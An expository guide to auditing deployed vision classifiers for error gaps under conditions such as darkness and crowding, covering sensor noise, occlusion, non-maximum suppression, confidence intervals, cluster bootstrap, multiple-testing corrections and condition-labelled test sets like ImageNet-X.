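# Auditing deployed vision classifiers for errors that depend on lighting, crowding and other ordinary conditions

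## What subgroup errors are and how light and crowding cause them

A vision classifier is a computer program that assigns an image, or something in an image, to a category. The simplest kind gives a whole photograph one label, such as "ox". A detector draws a box around each object it recognises, and a face recognition system identifies whose face is in the box. All of these are classifiers in the broad sense. Nearly all are neural networks, which learn from labelled examples, and their uses now range from emergency braking in cars to reading X-rays.

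Developers usually report a vision classifier's accuracy as one average over a set of test images. That average can be high even if the classifier regularly fails in the dark or where people stand close together. Darkness and crowding are conditions, meaning properties of the scene or of how someone photographed it. The inputs that share a condition, or a combination such as night and rain, form a subgroup. Many researchers say "slice" instead, and Stanford AI Lab's *Discovering systematic errors with cross-modal embeddings* also lists "subpopulation" and "stratum" as synonyms.

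### Measuring a subgroup error

Write e(S) for the error rate in a subgroup S, that is, the number of wrong answers in S divided by the number of inputs in S. Two measures compare it with the error rate elsewhere:

error gap = e(S) − e(all other inputs)

error ratio = e(S) / e(all inputs)

*A Multimodal Slice Discovery Framework for Systematic Failure Detection and Explanation* (Liu, Bhatia and Fetit, 2026) defines a systematic failure as an error rate that is far higher among images with some attribute than among images of the same class without it. The gap is based on the same comparison. Stanford AI Lab instead compares the subgroup with overall performance, as the ratio does. The choice makes little difference for a small subgroup, but a subgroup that fills most of the test set pulls the overall figure towards its own, and the ratio then understates the problem.

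Suppose 95% of the test images show daylight scenes and 5% show night scenes, and the classifier misclassifies 3% of the daylight images and 40% of the night images.

| Subgroup | Images | Error rate | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daylight | 9,500 | 3% | 285 |
| Night | 500 | 40% | 200 |
| All | 10,000 | 4.85% | 485 |

The overall error rate of 4.85% hides the classifier's poor performance at night. The error gap for night is 37 percentage points, the error ratio is about 8.2, and night images make up one-twentieth of the test set but about two-fifths of the errors. In general, the overall error rate equals the error rate on the other inputs plus p times the gap, where p is the subgroup's share of the test set (here 3% + 0.05 × 37% = 4.85%). The rarer the condition, the less its gap raises the average. A rival classifier with 5% error by day and by night would have a worse average, so a buyer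 who compared only averages would choose the classifier that fails far more often at night. On a camera that takes half its pictures after dark, that classifier would have an error rate of 21.5%.

Detectors can go wrong by missing an object or by reporting one that is not there. To count these errors, an evaluator matches each predicted box to a true one by their intersection over union (IoU), the area the two boxes share divided by the area they cover together, and usually accepts a match above 0.5. Feifel, Franke and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Evaluation of Deep Neural Networks for Pedestrian Detection*, set out the procedure formally. The matches yield two rates:

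recall = objects found / (objects found + objects missed)

precision = correct detections / (correct detections + false detections)

Precision and recall both depend on the detector's operating threshold. A detector gives every box a confidence score, and a deployed system reports only the boxes that score above the threshold. Lowering the threshold raises recall and usually lowers precision. Researchers often avoid choosing a threshold by quoting average precision (AP), a score from 0 to 100 that summarises precision over many levels of recall, but a deployed system has to run at one threshold. For this reason Vinaykumar and Kamasani (2026), in *AegisBench*, a test of drone-based detectors for search and rescue, set each detector's threshold once on clear images and kept it fixed. They also point out that low recall is hard to notice in operation. A false alarm draws attention, but a frame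 without boxes looks the same whether the hillside is empty or the detector has missed a person lying on it.

### What dim light does to an image

A camera pixel counts photons, and photons arrive at random. If a pixel receives N photons on average during an exposure, the count varies between exposures with a standard deviation of √N, so the ratio of signal to noise is N/√N, or √N. A quarter of the light halves that ratio. The camera's electronics add read noise, which does not shrink as the light fades. *SpaceDG* (2026), a benchmark of degraded images, models a dark photograph as exactly this combination, a random photon count plus read noise. With read noise of standard deviation σ, the ratio becomes

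signal-to-noise ratio = N / √(N + σ²)

*Event-based object detection under adverse lighting and motion* (Feng and Zhou, 2026) simulates a camera whose pixels hold at most 10,000 electrons, one for each detected photon, with read noise of 5 electrons. A full pixel has a signal-to-noise ratio of about 100. Dimming the scene by seven stops (each stop halves the light) leaves 78 electrons and a ratio just under 8. A dark coat that reflects a tenth as much light yields 8 electrons and a ratio of 1.4. The difference between the coat and a slightly darker doorway behind it is then smaller than the noise, which is why night photographs lose contrast.

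The camera can raise its gain, which brightens the picture but amplifies the photon noise along with the signal. It can also lengthen the exposure to collect more photons, but then anything moving blurs.

Ma, Laydevant and colleagues (2026), in *Machine vision with small numbers of detected photons per inference*, simulated small pictures of clothes at falling light levels. They computed the mutual information between picture and label, which measures how much can be learned about the correct label from the picture. It dropped rapidly once a frame held fewer than roughly 10,000 to 100,000 photons, and so did the accuracy of a neural network trained on such frames. At 1,000 photons, a person has trouble telling a pullover from a shirt. By a result in information theory, no later processing can restore what the sensor failed to record. The calculation includes only photon noise, so real cameras,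 which have other sources of noise, do worse.

Recordings from real roads also show a large loss of accuracy in low light. Feng and Zhou used a car carrying a colour camera and an event camera, a sensor whose pixels report changes in brightness and which works far better in the dark. A detector trained on the colour images scored 39.7 AP in well-lit frames and 21.3 in low light. In low light it found 38% of the people and 3% of those who appeared small, while a detector using the event camera found 69% and 30%. Annotators labelled the dark frames using images reconstructed from the event data, so the reference labels did not depend on what was visible in the colour images.

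The dark and bright frames came from different scenes, so something other than light might explain part of the drop. To check, Feng and Zhou artificially darkened six of the brighter sequences. The colour detector kept 87% of its AP up to three stops of darkening, while gain could still compensate. It kept only 36% at six stops and 18% at seven. The real loss was milder than the simulated one, probably because streets have lamps and the real camera had more room to increase its exposure.

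The evidence on blur is less clear. In low light, the colour detector found 43% of nearly static medium-sized objects but only 19% of the fastest, which is consistent with long exposures smearing moving objects. But in well-lit frames it found only 11% of the fastest, although that group had just 114 objects. Speed hurts detection at any light level, and we can't tell from these data how much of the harm comes from longer exposures at night.

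### What crowding does

People in a crowd hide one another, which specialists call crowd occlusion to distinguish it from occlusion by cars, signs or bushes. Feifel and colleagues list published results for pedestrian detectors from 2018 to 2022 on CityPersons, a set of street photographs. Averaged over a range of thresholds, the detectors missed about 9% to 11% of people who were at least 65% visible and 33% to 53% of those who were less visible. These figures mix both kinds of occlusion, but an earlier analysis, *Repulsion Loss* (2017), attributed most missed pedestrians to crowd occlusion. Predicted boxes shifted to a neighbour or stretched to cover two people.

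People also tend to appear smaller in photographs of crowds, because the camera has to be farther away to fit everyone in. In the road recordings of Feng and Zhou, an increase of one standard deviation in log box area multiplied the odds of detection by between five and seven, while the same increase in brightness multiplied them by about 1.35 for the colour detector. An auditor who compares crowded scenes with sparse ones without matching the size of the people may be measuring the effect of distance rather than crowding.

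Crowding causes a different problem for classifiers that give one label per image, because a cluttered scene contains several things they could correctly name. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2020), in *From ImageNet to Image Classification*, had people relabel 10,000 pictures from ImageNet, a standard collection with 1,000 categories and a single official label per picture. More than a fifth of the pictures contained objects from at least two categories, and every model's accuracy was about 10 percentage points lower on those pictures. The drop almost disappeared when the researchers accepted the name of any object present, which suggests that much of the apparent crowding error comes from incomplete labels. *Automated Classification of Model Errors on ImageNet* (2024) likewise attributed up to 60% of models' errors to missing labels for other objects in the picture.

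Crowding also causes detector errors after the neural network has run. The network typically proposes many overlapping boxes for each object. Non-maximum suppression then keeps the box with the highest score, deletes every other box whose IoU with it exceeds a set limit, and repeats this with the boxes that remain. This treats two boxes with a large overlap as showing the same object, even when they don't. For two people of equal size side by side, with boxes of width w and centres a distance d apart, the IoU is (w − d)/(w + d). With a limit of 0.5, the procedure deletes one person's box whenever d is less than a third of w.

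Huang, Ge and colleagues (2020), in *NMS by Representative Region*, measured this loss by simulating a perfect detector. They treated the true boxes of all 99,481 people in a test set of crowded photographs as predictions and ran the clean-up step with the limit at 0.5. Only 90,232 boxes remained, so the step alone lost 9% of the people. A limit of 0.7 would reduce the loss to 1%, but with a real detector it lets through more duplicate boxes. *Coordinate Frame Recovery, Per Class NMS and Null Return Modelling* (2026) describes the same trade-off for a roadside laser scanner. Raising the limit for pedestrians from 0.3 to 0.7 increased the mean AP across classes from 7.5 to 43, and switching suppression off lowered it to 3.8. *Ultralytics YOLO26* (2026) presents a detector with a mode that needs no suppression, but notes that most detectors built on convolutional networks still rely on it.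 An auditor can ask which kind is in use and where the limit is set.

### Three causes of a subgroup error

Apart from wrong labels, the clean-up step and deliberately planted backdoors, a gap between night and day can have three causes. The information may be missing from the image, the condition may have been rare in training, or the model may have relied on a spurious correlation, which is a link between a feature and a label that holds in the training data but not in general.

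Missing information limits how low any classifier's error can go. Chen, Johansson and Sontag (2018), in *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?*, split the expected error in a group into noise, bias and variance. Noise is the error that even the best possible predictor would make from the same inputs. Bias is the error from a model too rigid to fit the group, and variance is the error that depends on which training examples the model happened to receive. They proved that if noise differs between two groups, a model can have equal error in both only if it gets additional information or does worse than the best possible predictor.

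When a model fails on an image, it is hard to tell from that alone whether the image contained enough information, but another model's success on the same image shows that it did. In the mildest of the darkened images that Vinaykumar and Kamasani tested on one dataset, one detector found 45% of the people and another found none, so the pixels contained enough information to find many of them. Under the severest darkening, every detector failed completely, yet retraining on moderately dark images recovered part of the loss. Some of the failure therefore came from a gap in training, but it is still unclear how much of the rest came from the sensor.

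Conditions that are rare in the training data increase error through variance. A model with few night images to learn from fits them poorly, and more of them should help. Chen and colleagues modelled the error in a group as αn^(−β) + δ, where n is the number of training examples and δ is the error that more data cannot remove. Auditors can fit this curve to each group to forecast how much new data would reduce its error, although δ is difficult to estimate from samples of ordinary size.

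Rarity seems to do much damage only when a subgroup is also visually difficult. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) examined a network that found 98.1% of hip fractures in X-rays, but 91.1% of cervical fractures, an uncommon type, and 90.0% of those a radiologist judged subtle. In a different set of X-rays, which a network sorted into normal and abnormal, images with metal implants were only 11% of the abnormal cases but among the easiest to classify, because metal is conspicuous.

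The standard example of a spurious correlation comes from the same work, in which Oakden-Rayner and colleagues tested a network that detects pneumothorax, a collapsed lung, in chest X-rays. The usual treatment is a tube called a chest drain, and 80% of the pneumothorax cases in the test set already had one. They scored the network by AUC, the probability that it ranks a random diseased case above a random healthy one (0.5 is chance). The AUC was 0.87 overall, 0.94 for cases with a drain and 0.77 for cases without one. The network had apparently learned to detect the drain, and it did worst on the untreated patients, whose lives a correct reading might save. Similarly, a car detector trained mostly on daytime images might come to depend on the shadow under the car, which is absent at night.

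What an auditor should recommend depends on the cause of the errors. If the information is missing from the image, more training will not recover it, and the operator needs lamps, another sensor or a rule against relying on the system after dark. If night images were rare in training, collecting more of them is the obvious remedy. If the detector depends on shadows, "night" is the wrong name for the subgroup, because the same errors will occur on overcast days, and an audit that compared only day with night would miss them. Jones and Glocker (2025), in *A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases*, argue more generally that different mechanisms may need different remedies, and *Subgroups Matter for Robust Bias Mitigation* (2025) urges practitioners to investigate the cause before they apply a fix.

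Poor training labels can produce the same pattern of errors. When Jones and Glocker deliberately mislabelled a quarter of the diseased cases in one patient group, accuracy fell significantly only where a patient's group was easy for a network to identify from the image. Darkness is about as easy to identify as any condition, so by the same reasoning careless labelling of night images would lower accuracy on night images.

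### Where the concern came from

Pedestrian detection researchers have reported results by degree of occlusion for well over a decade, following a 2009 test protocol. Fairness research, such as that of Chen and colleagues, compared error rates between groups of people. In both cases, somebody had already chosen the groups. In a 2020 conference paper, Oakden-Rayner and colleagues drew attention to groups that nobody had specified. They called the problem hidden stratification. A label such as "lung cancer" covers several visually distinct diseases, and the more common ones dominate the average, so a model can fail on a rare but dangerous one without anyone seeing it in the results. They proposed three ways to find these failures: experts can list and label the subgroups in advance, a reviewer can look for patterns in the errors, or an algorithm can cluster the images and flag clusters with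 high error.

Regulatory practice has since adopted the idea. According to *Regulatory considerations for medical imaging AI/ML devices in the United States*, submissions to the regulator include results by patient group, disease type and image acquisition conditions, such as the scanner and its settings. Results can be broken down this way only if someone recorded the condition. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) argues that such breakdowns still miss properties of the image signal that no clinical record contains. Similarly, if a street camera's log records the time of day but not whether the lamp was working, it cannot be used to compare results with and without the lamp.

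Auditors of a deployed classifier therefore try to find the conditions in which the system, at its operating threshold, errs much more often than elsewhere. They also try to determine how large the gap is, what causes it and whether it persists in deployment. They can estimate the size of a gap from test images labelled by condition, with a confidence interval that depends on the number of images. They can test whether the condition itself causes the errors by darkening or blurring an image and changing nothing else. Automated search may find subgroups that nobody thought to label. In field trials, auditors send known participants past a working system and count how many it misses. The system's own alert records cannot provide this count, because a person it fails to detect generates no alert.

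## What a limited sample can show about a subgroup

If an auditor labels 40 night images and finds 8 errors, the error rate in that sample is 20%. The audit is meant to estimate the rate over all the night images the system will process, and a different 40 might easily have contained 5 errors or 12. A 95% confidence interval gives a range for the overall rate, calculated by a method that captures the true value in about 95% of samples.

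### Intervals and sample sizes

The simplest method, the Wald interval, adds and subtracts 1.96√(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the observed error rate and n the number of images. For the night images it gives 8% to 32%. It breaks down when errors are rare, and an auditor who saw no errors at all would get an interval from 0% to 0%. *Confidence Intervals for Error Rates in 1:1 Matching Tasks* (2023) warns that in face matching, where good systems seldom err, Wald intervals may miss the true rate much more often than they should. The Wilson interval behaves better, because it includes every rate that would make the observed count unsurprising. Its limits are

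[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96

For 8 errors in 40 images, the Wilson interval runs from about 10% to 35%. For 80 errors in 400 images, it runs from about 16% to 24%. Ten times as many images make the interval only about three times narrower, because its width shrinks with the square root of the number of images.

If the classifier makes no errors on n images, its highest plausible error rate is the rate p that would give an error-free result only 5% of the time. Solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 gives p ≈ 3/n, so 40 night images without an error are compatible with a true error rate of up to 7.5%. Mansfield and Wayman (2002) call this the Rule of 3 in *Best Practices in Testing and Reporting Performance of Biometric Devices*, a guide from the UK National Physical Laboratory. They also give a Rule of 30, under which a tester needs at least 30 errors to be 90% confident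 that the true rate is within 30% of the observed rate, in relative terms. Even a 50% margin requires 11 errors, and the night sample has only 8.

Detecting a gap takes more images than most people expect. Suppose the classifier misclassifies 10% of daytime images and night images make up one-twentieth of the test set. The auditor tests at the usual 5% significance level and wants an 80% chance of detecting the gap if it exists. The number of night images required is roughly

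n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)/r] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ is the error rate at night, p₂ the rate by day and r the number of day images per night image, here 19.

| True error rate at night | Gap | Night images | Whole test set, if sampled at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 20 points | 42 | 840 |
| 20% | 10 points | 130 | 2,600 |
| 15% | 5 points | 415 | 8,300 |
| 12% | 2 points | 2,170 | 43,400 |

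With only 40 night images, the auditor would detect the 10-point gap about one time in three, so a finding of "no significant difference" would give very little information about how the classifier performs at night.

Figures from medical imaging are of the same order of magnitude. *Performance uncertainty in medical image analysis* (2026) reports that a typical study needs about 1,000 cases for an interval 5 points wide on balanced accuracy, the average of the recall for each class. The number needed ranged from tens to thousands, depending on the measure and the task.

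### Repeated frames and repeated people

These formulas assume that the images are independent, and video frames are not. If a detector misses a man in a dark coat in one frame, it will probably miss him in the next, so the second frame adds little information. For n frames in videos of m frames each, the equivalent number of independent images is

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

where ρ is the correlation between errors in the same video, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). Take 400 night frames from ten videos, with 40 frames per video and a correlation of 0.5. They are worth about 20 independent images. An auditor who found 80 errors in them would know less about the classifier than one who found 8 errors in 40 unrelated photographs.

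The same applies to people who walk past a face recognition camera several times. Some people are harder to recognise than others, and extra passes by the same volunteers don't average out those differences. Mansfield and Wayman point out that ten attempts from each of 100 people are not equivalent to one attempt from each of 1,000. They still accept repeated attempts as a compromise, because recruiting is expensive. They estimate that the effort needed to get one attempt from each of 240 volunteers could instead yield 1,200 attempts from 200 volunteers. They advise recruiting as many people as is practical first, then collecting repeats, preferably on different days.

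An auditor can allow for the dependence with a cluster bootstrap, which resamples whole videos or people:

1. Draw videos at random from the test set, with replacement, until there are as many as in the original.
2. Keep every frame of each video drawn, and include the frames twice if the video comes up twice.
3. Calculate the night error rate, the day error rate and the gap from this resampled set.
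4. Repeat several thousand times, and take the middle 95% of the gaps as the interval.

Resampling single frames instead of whole videos would make the confidence interval too narrow, because frames from the same video are related. *Masked complex non-decimated wavelet features for patient-level classification of contrast-enhanced mammography* (2026) makes the same argument for resampling patients rather than images, since a patient's images share anatomy and disease.

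How much difference this makes depends mostly on the size of the clusters. *Prediction or Persistence?* (2026), a test of models that predict what happens next in a video, scored 27,000 trials from 704 videos, or about 38 per video. Resampling by video made the intervals up to 2.12 times as wide as resampling by trial. By the formula above, a correlation of only about 0.09 would widen them that much and reduce the 27,000 trials to the equivalent of about 6,000. *Accuracy and Cost Claims Do Not Survive Re-Execution in Agentic VideoQA* (2026) used an average of only 1.39 questions per video, and resampling by video barely changed the intervals.

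The right unit is sometimes larger than the video, because videos from one night share the weather, and videos from one camera share a lens and a street lamp. *Prediction or Persistence?* tried successively coarser units. Moving from videos to the actors who appeared in them widened the intervals by at most a further 13%, so grouping by video had already accounted for nearly all the dependence. A street-camera audit could compare videos, nights and cameras in the same way, although the bootstrap becomes unreliable with only a handful of cameras.

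### Testing many subgroups at once

Auditors usually test more than one condition. Suppose they record eight, each with two values, such as dark or bright and crowded or sparse. Single conditions define 16 subgroups, and the 28 pairs of conditions, with four combinations each, define another 112. If the classifier had no real gap in any of these 128 subgroups, testing each at the 5% level would still flag about 6 on average (0.05 × 128). Because many subgroups overlap, the false alarms tend to occur together, but their expected number stays the same.

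Checking conditions only one at a time, without their pairs, can also miss serious errors. *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* (Kearns, Neel and colleagues, 2017) gives an example with race and gender that carries over to images. Suppose half the images are dark and half are crowded, independently, and the classifier fails on every dark, sparse image and every bright, crowded one, and no others. Its error rate is then 50% on dark, bright, crowded and sparse images alike, so comparing dark with bright or crowded with sparse shows no gap.

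The Bonferroni correction limits false alarms by dividing the significance level by the number of tests. With 128 subgroups, a gap counts as significant only if its p-value (the probability of a gap at least as large as the one observed, if no real gap existed) is below 0.05/128, or about 0.0004. This keeps the chance of even one false alarm below 5%, however much the subgroups overlap. To retain an 80% chance of detecting a real gap, the auditor needs about 2.5 times as many images in each subgroup as an uncorrected test would need. Auditors still often leave their tests uncorrected, as the UK National Physical Laboratory did in its field trials of face recognition.

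Auditors who can tolerate some false alarms may prefer to control the false discovery rate, the expected share of flagged subgroups that have no real problem. The usual method is the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest k for which the kth p-value is at most kα/m, and flags the subgroups with the k smallest p-values. With α set to 10%, about one flag in ten may be false.

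For the night sample, if the expected error rate is 10%, the chance of 8 or more errors in 40 images is 4.2%, which passes an uncorrected one-sided test. But that is about 100 times the Bonferroni threshold, and Benjamini–Hochberg at 10% would flag the night subgroup only if it also flagged at least 53 others. The sample with 80 errors in 400 images easily passes all three tests.

A third remedy is to search one half of the data and confirm on the other. The auditor can search the first half by any method, including the subgroup discovery algorithms described later. If the search produces five candidates, the auditor runs only five tests on the second half, each at a level of 1% instead of 0.04%. The second half also gives an unbiased estimate of each gap. The estimate from the first half tends to be too large, because the search picks out subgroups whose error rates are high by chance as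 well as those with real problems. The method fails if frames from the same video land in both halves, so the auditor must split by video or person.

### Why nobody can check every combination

An auditor who checks combinations of any length from eight two-valued conditions has 3⁸ − 1 = 6,560 subgroups to check, because each condition can take either value or be left out. A computer can check these in moments, but with 30 conditions there are about 200 trillion subgroups.

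Kearns and colleagues studied whether a cleverer method could avoid this enumeration. They measured the seriousness of a violation as

(share of the population in the subgroup) × (difference between the subgroup's rate and the overall rate)

and asked for an algorithm that finds a subgroup above a given limit whenever one exists. They proved that this problem is equivalent to one in learning theory called weak agnostic learning, which means finding a simple rule that predicts a label somewhat better than guessing, without assuming that any rule predicts it perfectly. The two are connected because an auditor can treat the classifier's decision on each input as the label and try to predict it from the conditions. If the decision is unusually common in wet, dark scenes, "wet and dark" is a useful predictor. Conversely, a rule that predicts the decision well, or the opposite of that rule, marks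 out a subgroup with an unusual rate. For false positives, the auditor applies the same method to the images where the right answer is "no", and the rule then predicts errors directly.

Weak agnostic learning is computationally hard even for rules that only join conditions with "and". So under standard assumptions in complexity theory, no algorithm is guaranteed to audit every such combination in polynomial time.

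For large subgroups, a shortage of data is not the main obstacle. Kearns and colleagues note that the error rates of 2ᵈ subgroups, defined by d attributes, can be estimated to within ε from a number of examples proportional to d/ε². Similarly, with a Bonferroni correction, running 6,560 tests instead of one requires only about 3.6 times as many images per subgroup. Rare conditions are harder to detect because Kearns and colleagues' measure weights each subgroup's gap from the average error rate by its share of the images. A night subgroup with 5% of the images and an error rate 35 points above average scores under 0.02, so detecting it takes a small ε and thousands of images. An audit also has to limit which subgroups it considers, since the set of all misclassified images is itself a subgroup with an error rate of 100%.

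The hardness result concerns the worst case, and learning problems that are hard in the worst case are often manageable on real data. Kearns and colleagues used ordinary regression to search a dataset on communities and crime with 18 protected attributes, and it found enough violations to train fairer classifiers. If a heuristic search reports that a detector fails in wet, dark, crowded scenes, anyone can check by counting errors on new images. But because of the hardness result, a search that reports nothing may have missed a bad combination, so an auditor can claim to have tested a stated list of subgroups but not to have shown that no bad subgroup exists.

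### Guarantees for a stated list of subgroups

*Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing* (Cherian and Candès, 2023) offers two kinds of guarantee for such a list. The method needs only the classifier's predictions and the true labels for a set of held-out examples, so it works for vision systems whose internals the auditor can't see.

The first guarantee is a set of bounds on the gaps that all hold at once with, say, 95% confidence. The method resamples the data many times. Each time, it scales every subgroup's deviation for the subgroup's size and records the largest. The 95th percentile of these maxima sets the margin of error. Overlapping subgroups tend to have correlated deviations, so the method doesn't widen the margin as if they were separate tests, as Bonferroni does. The second guarantee limits the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of flagged subgroups that are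 flagged wrongly. Cherian and Candès apply Benjamini–Hochberg to bootstrap p-values and prove that it controls this rate in large samples if the subgroups don't overlap, or if each outcome is simply right or wrong. Most classifier audits score outcomes as right or wrong, so they can test overlapping subgroups such as "night" and "night and rain" together.

They tried the flags on COMPAS, a program that scores how likely criminal defendants are to reoffend, using data on 6,781 people. Previous work had found more false positives among African-American defendants. They tested combinations of race, sex and age, and flagged nearly every subgroup under 25 for a false positive rate more than 5 points above average.

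The guarantees hold only approximately in small samples. In one simulation at a nominal 90% confidence level, all the bounds held in 84% of trials with 100 data points and in 88% with 1,600. With 100 points, the method could confirm 15% of the groups that truly met a performance standard, and with 1,600 it could confirm 74%.

Two later methods replace the bootstrap with empirical likelihood, which reweights the data points to fit a hypothetical gap and measures how unequal the weights have to be. *Empirical Likelihood-Based Fairness Auditing* (Tang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) reports that, in simulations with two groups and 2,000 data points, the method's 95% confidence regions contained the true values 94.8% of the time, compared with 90% for the bootstrap. A simplified version cut the computing time for a set of simulations with ten groups from 50 minutes to about two seconds. However, the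 proof that the method controls false discoveries covers only subgroups that don't overlap, so the older result is more useful for conditions that can occur together. The method also issues a "certificate of fairness" whenever the data don't show a gap, so a classifier could receive one just because 40 night images were too few to reveal its errors.

Tang, Xie and Zhu (2026), in *Tolerance-Based Fairness Auditing*, instead test whether a gap exceeds a tolerance fixed in advance, such as 5 points. They offer a formal test for findings and two screening tests for early warning. In large samples, the formal test wrongly declares a violation at most 5% of the time, even when the true gap equals the tolerance. The more sensitive screening test would do so about 13% of the time at the suggested settings, but would miss fewer real violations. An auditor could screen many conditions this way, then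 run the formal test on new data. The formal and screening tests both assume independent data, as earlier methods do, so video frames need separate treatment.

All these methods also assume that the auditor fixes the list and the sample in advance. But auditors often look at a few errors, guess a pattern and collect more images to test it. An auditor who keeps recalculating an ordinary p-value as images come in, and stops when it falls below 5%, will eventually get a "significant" result even if nothing is wrong. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (Zhou, Vossler and colleagues, 2026) allows auditors to work this way by treating the audit as a series of bets. The auditor starts with a stake of 1 and bets on errors, at odds that give no expected profit if every subgroup above a minimum size meets the target. The chance that the stake ever reaches 20 is then at most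 5%, whichever subgroups the auditor samples and whenever the auditor stops.

Suppose the target error rate is at most 10% and the auditor bets that the rate at night is 20%. Each error doubles the stake (0.2/0.1), and each correct answer multiplies it by 0.89 (0.8/0.9). After 8 errors in 40 images, the stake is about 5.9, which is too low to conclude anything. The auditor can keep testing, though, and if the next 40 images also contain 8 errors, the stake reaches 35 and the audit has found a failure. Zhou and colleagues designed the method for generative AI and sometimes reached conclusions from 20 observations. The method shows that some subgroup misses the target but doesn't estimate by how much. They also warn that passing a weak auditor's audit does not certify a system as robust.

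### Cheaper measurements of rare conditions

Random sampling wastes labels when a condition is rare. *Conformance as a Distribution* (2026) calculates that a guarantee for a subgroup that makes up 1% of inputs requires a random sample 100 times as large as an audit of that subgroup alone. If the camera's log records the time or the exposure setting, an auditor can pick out night images before anyone labels them. Getting the 130 night images in the table above would then take 130 labels instead of 2,600, plus labels for enough day images to compare them with. The auditor can still calculate the overall error rate by weighting each subgroup's rate by that subgroup's true share of the footage.

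Targeted sampling assumes that the auditor picks images at random within the condition, or at least knows each image's chance of selection and weights it accordingly. Choosing night images because the detector had low confidence or raised an alert would distort the estimated error rate. The result also applies only to the condition recorded in the log, which may be the time of day rather than how dark the scene was.

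Another model can also do some of the labelling. In prediction-powered inference, a second model judges whether the classifier erred on a large set of images, and people judge a small random sample of them. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) gives the estimate as

λ × (mean model judgement on the unlabelled images) + mean of (human judgement − λ × model judgement) on the labelled images

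where each judgement is 1 for an error and 0 otherwise, and λ sets how much to rely on the model. Suppose the model reports errors on 15% of 10,000 unlabelled night images. On 400 others, people find errors in 20% and the model in 14%. With λ = 1, the estimate is 15% + (20% − 14%) = 21%. If people and model disagree on 8% of the labelled images, the margin of error is about 2.8 points, against 3.9 from the human labels alone. Matching that precision without the model would take about 785 human labels.

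The estimate is unbiased for any fixed λ, even if the model is biased, because it uses the human labels to measure and remove the model's bias. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) notes that treating the model's judgements as real labels, without this correction, produces too many false findings. The method needs the labelled images to be a random sample of the same kind of footage as the unlabelled ones. *Optimized Labeling Resource Allocation for Prediction-Assisted Inference via OPAL* (2026) relaxes this requirement by choosing which images people should label and correcting for the choice, but the basic version of its method still assumes the model was trained independently of the audit sample.

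The savings disappear when the model's judgements are uninformative, which may well happen in the dark, since a second model working from the same pixels is likely to miss the same people. Human labels have a similar weakness, because the correction moves the estimate towards what the annotators could see. If they overlook a person in a black frame, the audit will record the detector's miss as a correct answer. Feng and Zhou avoided this by labelling dark scenes from a second sensor.

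## Test sets labelled by condition

In the most direct kind of audit, every test image is labelled with its conditions as well as its content. The auditor runs the classifier on all the images and reports the error rate for each condition. Most of the difficulty is in producing the labels, which requires someone to decide, for example, which images count as night.

### How images get their condition labels

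People can judge a condition by eye, the camera's records can supply it, or a program can compute it from the pixels.

Human judgement works badly where the condition is hard to see. *Bias Behind the Wheel* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested pedestrian detectors on street photographs. Two annotators sorted 5,933 images into rainy and not rainy, and a third person settled disagreements. The annotators agreed closely, but nobody could classify 1,856 of the images, so the researchers left those out of the comparison. On average, the detectors missed 23.8% of adults in the full set but only about 19% in the images with a weather label. If adults were spread evenly over the images, the detectors missed about 35% of those in the omitted ones. Dropping ambiguous images can therefore remove many of the errors an audit is looking for.

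Records such as the time of day are easy to obtain and consistent, but coarse. Li and colleagues used the day and night labels supplied with their photographs, and in one collection "day" included dawn and dusk.

A program can label millions of images at almost no cost. For *Wake Vision*, a dataset for detecting whether a person is present, Banbury, Njor and colleagues (2024) averaged the grey values in each image on a scale from 0 (black) to 255 (white), then labelled the image dark if the average was below 85 and bright if it was above 170. This average measures the brightness of the picture rather than the light in the scene, so a night street photographed with a long exposure can come out mid-grey, and a photo taken at noon can be labelled dark because a black dog fills the frame.

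### ImageNet-X

*ImageNet-X* (Youbi Idrissi, Bouchacourt and colleagues, 2022), the largest early effort of this kind, used human comparison to label all 50,000 validation images of ImageNet and 12,000 of its training images for 16 factors. These include pose, background, colour, texture, darker or brighter lighting, other objects in the picture, and whether an object or a person blocks the view. Another factor, "subcategory", covers unusual types within a class, such as a minivan among cars.

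Annotators saw each picture beside three typical pictures of the same class, because it is hard to say how a picture is unusual without others to compare it with. The typical pictures were those that ResNet-50, a widely used neural network, had classified correctly with the highest confidence. Annotators ticked every factor on which the picture being labelled differed from these, then described the main difference in words. The label "darker" therefore means darker than typical pictures of that class, which may themselves be dim.

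Annotators ticked pose for about 80% of the images and background for about 70%, which made those labels nearly useless for telling images apart. The researchers therefore kept one top factor per image, the ticked factor closest in meaning to the annotator's written description, as judged by a language model. This also shrank the rarer subgroups:

| Factor | Images with the factor ticked | Images with it as top factor |
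|---|---|---|
| Pose | 39,862 | 15,031 |
| Multiple objects | 1,837 | 41 |
| Darker | 515 | 123 |
| Blocked by an object | 219 | 80 |
| Blocked by a person | 105 | 60 |
| Brighter | 95 | 45 |

Youbi Idrissi and colleagues studied about 2,200 models and compared 209 of them factor by factor. Models with similar overall accuracy had similar accuracy on each factor, whatever their design. Most did poorly on subcategory, texture, shape, multiple objects and objects that blocked the view. They did relatively well on pose, background, colour, darker images and brighter images. Models trained on more data did better on every factor, while training methods meant to improve robustness made little difference.

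One Vision Transformer, a type of network that processes an image as a grid of patches, misclassified 16% of images overall. Texture, occlusion and subcategory were each 2.02 to 2.11 times as common among its errors as in the whole set. This ratio equals the error ratio defined earlier, so the model misclassified roughly a third of the images in those subgroups.

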